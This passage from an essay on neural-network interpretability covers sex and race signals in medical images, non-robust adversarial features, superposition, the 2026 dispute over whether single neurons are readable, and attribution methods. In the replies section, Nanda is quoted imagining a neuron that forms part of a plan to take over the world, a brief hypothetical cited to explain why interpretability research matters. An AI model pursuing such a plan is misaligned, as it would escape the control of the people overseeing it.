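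Later work has not established which features the networks use. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) used two networks to identify sex from images of eyes damaged by diabetes, and reached 0.72 and 0.75. The heatmaps highlighted the macula, the central area of the retina, in women's eyes, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men's. The researchers wrote that the specific features behind this pattern remain unclear.

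Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, predicted sex from 42 measurements of features that ophthalmologists already know, including the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. Their simple statistical model reached 80.4 per cent in people over 40. They compare this with 97 per cent for Google's networks and describe the features that the networks use as elusive. They call both figures accuracies, but both appear to be AUCs. The comparison is rough, since the 42 measurements come from 1,653 people on one Japanese island and the Google networks trained on far more data. Still, known features seem to explain a good part of the signal, though not all of it.

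### Race in X-rays and scans

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images in which radiologists see no sign of it. The researchers treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one, which makes the result more puzzling. They tested several possible explanations, mostly by checking how well each one predicted race without the image. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients. The paired figures for bone density and for diagnosed diseases come from two datasets, while both figures for body mass index come from the same dataset.

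| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with bone density information removed | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 and 0.52 |
| Diagnosed diseases alone | 0.61 and 0.57 |
| Single mammogram | 0.82 |
| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

None of the simple explanations comes close to accounting for how well the networks predicted race. A label or token peculiar to one hospital can't be the cause either, because networks trained on chest X-rays from one source still scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on X-rays from others. The networks could still predict race when the researchers cropped the images, added noise, or filtered out either the fine detail or the broad shading, so the information is not confined to one part of the image or one level of detail.

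These tests rule out each explanation as the whole cause, but not a combination of them, and density and age together did better than density alone. A network can add up many weak cues, as even the bank's single neuron does with three. Some of the cues may come from the way hospitals take the pictures. William Lotter, in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), found that technical settings affect what networks predict about race. Part of the signal would then reflect hospitals rather than bodies, as with the pneumonia networks.

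Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The new layer reached 0.86, so the information was available inside a network that nobody had trained to predict race. The experiment does not show whether the network used that information to detect disease. The researchers worry that if a network did use race and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell.

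### Patterns in images that people barely see

An adversarial example is an image with small changes that people hardly notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes alter patterns that help to predict what is in the picture but that people do not use. The usual explanation had been that the changes exploit a flaw in the network.

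They define a feature as a number f(x) calculated from an image x. Suppose the label y is +1 for a dog and −1 for anything else. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, which means the feature tends to indicate the right label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when somebody changes every image, within a small fixed limit, to push the feature towards the wrong label. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust in this sense.

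To find out whether networks can learn from such features, the researchers built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They took each training photograph and changed its pixels very slightly until the classifier put it in a different class. In one version of the experiment each class had a fixed substitute, so a photograph of a dog, for example, became a "frog" to the classifier.
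3. They gave the changed photograph the new label. A person would still see a dog, with the label "frog".
4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network was right 43.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent. In another version, which chose the new class at random for each photograph, it was right 63.3 per cent of the time. A network trained on the normal data reached about 95 per cent. If the new network had learned only what people see, it would have called real dogs frogs and got nearly everything wrong. The tiny changes therefore carried information about real frogs that the network could learn, even though people could not see it.

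The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). He accepts that these features may be predictive, but asks whether they are properties of the things in the pictures or artefacts, by-products of the way networks process images. Similarly, lens flare in a photograph may help somebody work out where the sun was, but nothing in the scene looked like it. Buckner argues that researchers need to determine which patterns are artefacts before they treat them as discoveries or discard them as noise.

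The experiment does not settle this, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection. A pattern could be useful in both sets because of how people gathered and shrank the photographs. Batra's phrase about facts of the dataset may apply here too.

### Methods that nobody taught

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out almost completely how a network does a much simpler task. They trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised these pairs, and only much later became able to add the others.

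People do this task by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is too large. The network had found another way:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. For a number a, it represents cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the two positions with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine. The result is the position of the sum.
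3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 when c is right and is smaller otherwise.

With only one value of k, the best wrong answers would score about 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network widened this gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies, or values of k. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing frequencies from the network's computation. Its performance suffered when they removed those five, but not when they removed the others.

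The identities the network uses to add are all in school textbooks, but nobody had thought of using them for this or expected a network to do so.

Other forms of automated design have produced methods that surprised engineers. In 1996, according to Nautilus, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used software to evolve an electronic circuit that could distinguish two tones. The finished circuit included components that were not connected to the rest but were still necessary. After several experiments, Thompson found that they worked through slight electromagnetic interference, which engineers normally try to prevent. The same layout failed on another batch of components.

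Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn such methods from a machine. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in its activations (particular combinations of values) that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that seemed poorly represented in human games.

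Four grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The sample was very small, and practice alone could explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples, without a definition.

### "Not yet identified" and "not identifiable"

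Humphreys distinguishes opacity that may end as people learn more from opacity that cannot end, and this distinction also applies to single features. Nobody had identified the grass in Pomerleau's images until he tested for it, and the same is true of the source tag, the blue border and the trigonometric method. Calling a feature unidentifiable is a much stronger claim, because it means that no amount of research would let people describe it or learn to recognise it.

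The retinal studies support the view that people can identify these features but had not yet done so. Researchers found five differences that they could measure and teach, and specialists who had been guessing learned to see them. The chess study also supports this view if being able to use a concept counts as identifying it, but less so if identifying a concept requires defining it in words.

The best candidates for unidentifiable features are the non-robust patterns and the signal for race, but neither proves that such features exist. Researchers can produce non-robust patterns at will and measure their effect. They lack a description of the patterns in terms of dogs and frogs, and if Buckner's worry is right, there may be none to find because the patterns are not really about dogs and frogs. The signal for race could be the sum of hundreds of faint differences in anatomy, health care and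 equipment. People might then identify every difference and still be unable to see race in an X-ray, because no one can add up hundreds of them by eye.

Published cases may also make features look easier to identify than they are, because researchers can describe a feature, such as the grass, only after finding it. The gap between a network's performance and what the known features achieve is a better guide to what is still missing. For the retina, measuring this gap would mean training a simple model on all the known features and comparing it with a network trained and tested on the same patients. Yamashita and colleagues' 0.80 and Google's 0.97 give only a first approximation of the gap, because they come from different patients.

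## Whether the meaning of single neurons can be read

If each hidden neuron stood for one thing, people could label the neurons one by one and use the labels to see what evidence the network was weighing. Some neurons have come close, such as the one in Hinton's family-tree network that tracked nationality. But most of NETtalk's neurons did not, and researchers looking for AlphaZero's concepts searched combinations of activations rather than single neurons.

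Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that people see as unrelated. For some years much of the field believed it could explain why such neurons were so common, and concluded that nobody could read a network neuron by neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped spread that view, announced that he no longer believed it.

### Why a feature need not have its own neuron

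Suppose a layer has two neurons. A picture of a cat gives them the activations 0.71 and 0.71, and a picture of a car gives them 0.71 and −0.71. (The max function doesn't allow negative activations, but other functions do.) Somebody who watched only the first neuron couldn't tell the two pictures apart, because its activation is the same for both. The next layer can separate them by combining both activations. A neuron there with weights of 0.71 and 0.71 gets a sum of about 1 for the cat and 0 for the car, and one with weights of 0.71 and −0.71 gets 0 for the cat and about 1 for the car.

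Each feature here is a direction, a fixed pattern of activations across the two neurons. On a graph with one neuron on each axis, the cat feature is an arrow pointing 45° above the horizontal, and the car feature is one pointing 45° below it. Because the arrows are at right angles, a car in the picture does not change the reading for cats.

### Five features in two neurons

Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles. A network can store more features than that if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Five features, for example, can sit around a circle, 72° apart:

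| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| piano | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| snow | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| bridge | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read a feature, the next layer uses that feature's row as its weights. A picture with only a cat in it gives activations of 1 and 0, so the reading for "cat" is 1. But the readings for "car" and "bridge" are both 0.31, the cosine of 72°, although the picture contains neither. The next layer can remove these false readings with a threshold, by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying the max function. "Car" and "bridge" then fall to zero, as do the other two features, whose readings were already negative. The reading for "cat" falls to 0.69, and a larger weight further on can bring it back up to 1.

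The false reading returns when the features on either side of "cat" appear together. A picture of a car on a bridge, with no cat, gives activations of 0.62 and 0. The reading for "cat" is 0.62, and 0.31 of it remains after the threshold. The car and the bridge partly cancel each other, so each reads only 0.19, and the threshold reduces both to zero. The next layer therefore receives evidence of a cat but none of the car or the bridge. A cat and a car together are read correctly, because they are neighbours on the circle and strengthen each other's readings. Five of the ten possible pairs are read wrongly.

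How much this matters depends on how often the bad pairs occur. If each feature appears in one picture in a hundred, independently of the others, a bad pair turns up in about one picture in 2,000. A network with one feature per neuron would never confuse the two features it kept, but it would miss the other three, at least one of which appears in about 3 per cent of pictures. Superposition is much the better choice in this case. If each feature appeared in half of all pictures, bad pairs alone would spoil about one picture in six, and superposition would look like a poor choice.

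*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied this trade-off in networks small enough to plot, and found that the networks represented extra features when the features were rare. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so it can hold a great many directions with overlaps much smaller than 0.31.

Superposition would make single neurons hard to read. The first neuron in the table rises for cats, cars and bridges and falls for pianos and snow, but this grouping has no meaning. If the five features never occurred together, the network could have put them around the circle in any order and worked equally well. A reader would first have to separate the directions, usually with a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

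### Other reasons for a mixed neuron

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. In the first example, both neurons respond to cats and to cars, but there are two neurons for two features, and the features' directions do not overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises researchers and grantmakers for often treating the two ideas as one. It cites a glossary in which Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, writes that superposition in neurons implies polysemanticity, since there are more features than neurons, but polysemanticity does not imply superposition.

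The difference matters because polysemantic neurons were a large part of the case for superposition in real networks. The same post quotes the toy models' creators, who call agreement with observed polysemanticity their "best validation". If those neurons are polysemantic for a reason other than superposition, the toy models lose much of that support.

The neuron may have a single meaning that the researcher does not recognise. A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical direction that tracks entropy. The examples that activate it would seem to have nothing in common to somebody who knows little thermodynamics. The ophthalmologists who couldn't tell male from female retinas were in much the same position until somebody told them where to look.

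### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it in *Zoom In* (2020) as a neuron that responds to unrelated things. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their description of it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

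Cammarata withdrew that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. He had opened the familiar grid of cat and car images and, for the first time, spent a few seconds asking what one thing the neuron might be detecting. He decided that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point.

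It is easy to find something that cats and cars have in common. Both have a pair of shiny round things at the front, for example, so "eyes or headlights" would also have fit the original images. Other images provide better evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The Dobermann result counts against "eyes or headlights", since a Dobermann has two eyes like a cat. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the nose of a bullet train activates the neuron and that round shapes inhibit it.

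Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. This more modest claim leaves open how well "V shape" predicts the neuron's response to a V that is not part of a cat, a car or anything similar. Even so, the label "V shape", unlike "cats and cars", would give an engineer reason to expect a response to the corner of a pool table.

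One reinterpreted neuron would not overturn a theory, but Cammarata has other evidence from the same network. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had taken this to be superposition, with the network storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

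Cammarata also retrained the network. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to Cammarata, the small versions had coarser categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If superposition occurs when a network has too few neurons, the small versions should have mixed unrelated things instead.

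This experiment is harder to dismiss than a new description of a neuron already studied, because the two theories predict different results. But "easy to interpret" was Cammarata's own judgement, in an essay he calls informal. The experiment also concerns image networks, whereas *Toy Models of Superposition* says that neurons with one clean feature seem especially rare in large language models.

### Recursive generalisation

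Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition, which he calls recursive generalisation. In his account, a neuron's role branches out during training from something it already detects, as with the "do it yourself" neuron. The things it detects are therefore related, whereas superposition would group unrelated things because they rarely occur together. If he is right, the grouping is a clue to how the network categorises the world, and separating it into parts would lose that information.

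In one frontier language model he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. He thought the mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. Translating the Bengali revealed the same link. Another neuron responds to the Titanic and to various things that seemed unrelated. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which his tool had missed because it analysed only the preceding words.

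These cases show that some mixtures look arbitrary only because the tools are poor, but not how many do. People are also good at finding links they expect to find. A fair test would include invented neurons, each responding to a random set of things, to see how often the same researchers found explanations for those too.

### What the percentages count

Neurons in many current language models can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, and Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately. In what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

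Many readers compared this with a figure from 2023. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI that became *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues). In that study, one language model read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A model then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real values. They applied this method to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 307,200 neurons, and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable on the project's most generous measure.

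| Share | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose automatic description predicted their activations well enough |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job |

The 1.7 and 90 per cent results differ in nearly every respect. Qwen3-32B is a much newer and larger model. Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons, since a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative passes twice. Most importantly, the tests measure different things. A description can be right about a neuron's main job and still predict its activations badly, because most of those activations are weak and may follow some other pattern. Zvi Mowshowitz also objects that the comparison is not like for like in *I Can See Everything*, his long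 and generally favourable review of the essay.

The 70 per cent figure, which Hindustan Times reports, is the better comparison because it concerns the same model. Cammarata obtained it with current AI tools, so better tools must account for part of the increase. A random sample of 500 is large enough to estimate such a share to within about four percentage points. The uncertainty is over what counts as "one main meaning", which the 2023 method defined more strictly and mechanically.

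Cammarata writes that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. The weak activations of a neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, include MAGA hats and people connected with him. In the sets he has examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share closer to 97 per cent, but these samples are small. He does not think a single score is important, and kept one only because early reviewers felt lost without it.

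### Replies to the essay

Some of the warmest praise came from people at OpenAI, one of whom thought the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and the company behind the essay had held talks about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic.

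IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

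Readable neurons give only part of an explanation, which must also cover how the network combines their outputs. Even the two-neuron network that computes "exactly one of a and b" shows this. Both of its hidden neurons have clear labels, but a person who knew the labels and not the weights leading out of the neurons could not tell that adding the second input switches the output off.

This may be why Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center could give a figure that seems to contradict Cammarata's. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. He also thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. It is hard to see how anyone could measure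 such a percentage, and it probably means "almost nothing". But a researcher could know what 90 per cent of the neurons mainly do and still understand almost nothing about how they work together.

According to the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it did not make the underlying problems easier. "Hunch" is a harsh but not absurd description of the language-model figures. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and says it is "highly speculative" that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs.

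### Tests on language models

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their paper does not check the 90 per cent figure. In this mixture-of-experts model, most neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router selects a few groups for each token.

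The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the selected experts, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that the weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, matter little for most predictions. Next they traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and sorted these connections into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The paper's appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", these could be counted as one role or two, and all these counts depend on such judgements.

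Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions were any use:

- Given a description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since "something about cars" would rule out most random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This recovered 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired at best.
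- The agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second and third tests are much more convincing than a person's judgement that a neuron has a clear meaning, because a vague or fanciful description should fail them. The paper's conclusion is more qualified than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have more than one meaning. Their case is strongest for the top and bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's activations.

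Some support has come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for St John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that added one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another would not count towards this figure.

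They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons involved mostly represent related things. A fact can therefore be readable from a group of neurons without being in any single one.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, however, examined several kinds of language model and found that even the neurons most important for one concept consistently responded to others. Different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap, so the same neuron might signal one thing at a moderate level and another at a high one. Goodfire's result does not rule this out. It shows that removing most weak activations increases the model's prediction error only slightly on average, but a small average increase can hide a large effect on a few rare inputs, which may be the ones that somebody checking the model cares about.

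The first outside test of Goodfire's sparsity result appeared on 28 November, in a forum post without peer review. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to keep the loss from rising by more than the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

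The group also points out that Goodfire's test left untouched one expert, which is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together, however, lowers the share it needs to 12 per cent. The group's study labelling neurons to test the 90 per cent claim is still to come.

Even if that study shows that Cammarata is right, and every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model gets an accurate one-line label, the model would still be hard to follow. To trace how it arrived at a single token, a person would have to read some 286,000 labels and then work out which of those neurons made a difference.

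## Measuring how much each input counted

When the bank turns down an applicant, she wants to know which facts about her counted against her, and a label on every neuron would be little help. Attribution methods give each input a score for how much it contributed to one particular output, without interpreting the hidden neurons.

For the bank's single neuron, each input's score is its term in the formula. With a hidden layer, there are several reasonable ways to calculate the scores, and they can give different results.

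### Four formulas

The simplest score is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to an input:

score of input i = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

Here f is the network's output and xᵢ is the value of input i. The slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. Training also uses slopes, but with respect to the weights. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Karen Simonyan and colleagues used slopes with respect to the inputs to make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered for its classification.

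Removal compares the output with and without an input:

score of input i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline)

The baseline is a value that stands for the absence of evidence, such as 0 for a missed payment or black for a pixel. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied this idea in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by covering parts of a photograph and observing how the output changed. A network may react to the cover itself, so some researchers fill the gap with plausible scenery instead, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes. Covering a whole patch can also credit a pixel with effects that come only from its neighbours, according to *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023).

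Removing inputs one at a time misses evidence that has a backup. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever at least one of two inputs is present, and both are. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that each input makes when it arrives:

score of input i = sum over all sets S of other inputs of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

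Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. In the backup example, each input now scores 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP, which averages over the values that an absent input might have had. They showed that these are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores and a base value add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that its contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are. An exact calculation for 784 pixels would need 2^784 sets, so software estimates the scores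 from a sample. Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describes 26 methods, including SHAP, as variations on removing inputs.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to correct a fault in the plain gradient. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Integrated gradients move all the inputs together from the baseline to their actual values and add up the slopes along the way:

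score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral.

### Four scores for one network

The small network with two hidden neurons is a useful test. It outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is present. Suppose both are present, so a = b = 1 and the output is 0, and the baseline for each input is 0.

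- **Gradient:** Both hidden neurons are on, so the output is 2 − a − b near this point. The slope is −1 for each input.
- **Removal:** Without a the output would be 1, and with it the output is 0. The score of a is 0 − 1 = −1, and b scores the same.
- **Shapley values:** If a arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1. If it arrives second, it lowers the output from 1 to 0. The average is 0, and again b scores the same.
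- **Integrated gradients:** As a and b rise together, the slope for each is +1 until they reach 0.5 and −1 after that. Each scores 0.

All of these numbers are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a, and removal measures the effect of taking a away while b stays. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the difference between this output and the baseline output among the inputs. Here that difference is zero and the two inputs have the same role, so each gets zero.

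An applicant who wants to know whether her recent move hurt her, given that she also has a new job, needs the score of −1, because a score of 0 would suggest that the move made no difference. But the two scores of −1 would be wrong as a division of the total, because they add up to −2 and her output is the same as that of somebody with neither a move nor a new job.

When only a is present, removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients all score a at 1 and b at 0. They give different scores when a = b = 1 because of the way the two inputs combine.

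The baseline also matters. If it is 0.5 for each input, perhaps because half of all applicants have each property, the baseline output is 1. Shapley values and integrated gradients then both give −0.5 per input instead of 0 for the same network and applicant. The baseline affects even the bank's single neuron. If 60 per cent of applicants have a stable job and the baseline is the average applicant, not having a stable job adds 0.9 to the log-odds instead of 0.

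Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree with each other. Suppose a bank sets one loan limit based on income and another based on the value of the house, then lends the smaller of the two. If the income limit is 1, the house limit is 3 and the baseline is 0 for both, the loan is 1. Integrated gradients attribute all of it to the income limit, because that limit is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each limit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function as an example, write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

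Researchers had hoped to settle such choices with axioms, properties that any good method should have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are unique. It gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods, but somebody still has to decide which axioms suit the applicant's question.

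### Randomising the network

A saliency map looks convincing when it highlights the bird in a photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end. After each stage they made a new map and compared it with the original. They did the same with smaller networks that recognised digits and clothing.

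The gradient map changed, as it should, and so did the map from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same picture no matter how many weights were random. Such a map can't help find a fault in the network, because it would look the same without the fault.

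With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was soon unrelated to the original. The method multiplies slopes by the pixel values (measured from a black baseline), so the photograph remains visible in the result. Somebody judging by eye could easily miss that the scores had changed.

The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. The gradient maps again changed, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained network.

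*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test as well as the plain gradient did. The objection seems fair, since any method has little else to highlight in a picture with only one object. But it does not explain away guided backpropagation's failure in the original experiments, where the map stayed the same after the network had lost everything it had learned.

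Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A map made by scrambling the network's weights would pass, because it would change when the weights changed, but it would be useless. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is more than the test can establish. Studies cited by Adebayo and colleagues have shown that people can also manipulate such explanations.

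### When the scores disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome, but did not expect the numbers to match. One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing it.

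The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which contains seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants and a commercial program's rating of their risk of reoffending. For a network trained to predict that rating, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants.

Much of this disagreement follows a pattern. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already distinguished local methods, which measure the effect of tiny changes, from global ones, which measure an effect relative to a baseline. The first pair is local and the second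 is global, so a good part of the disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things.

Other results are harder to explain in this way. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input) ranked whole regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, and their rankings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

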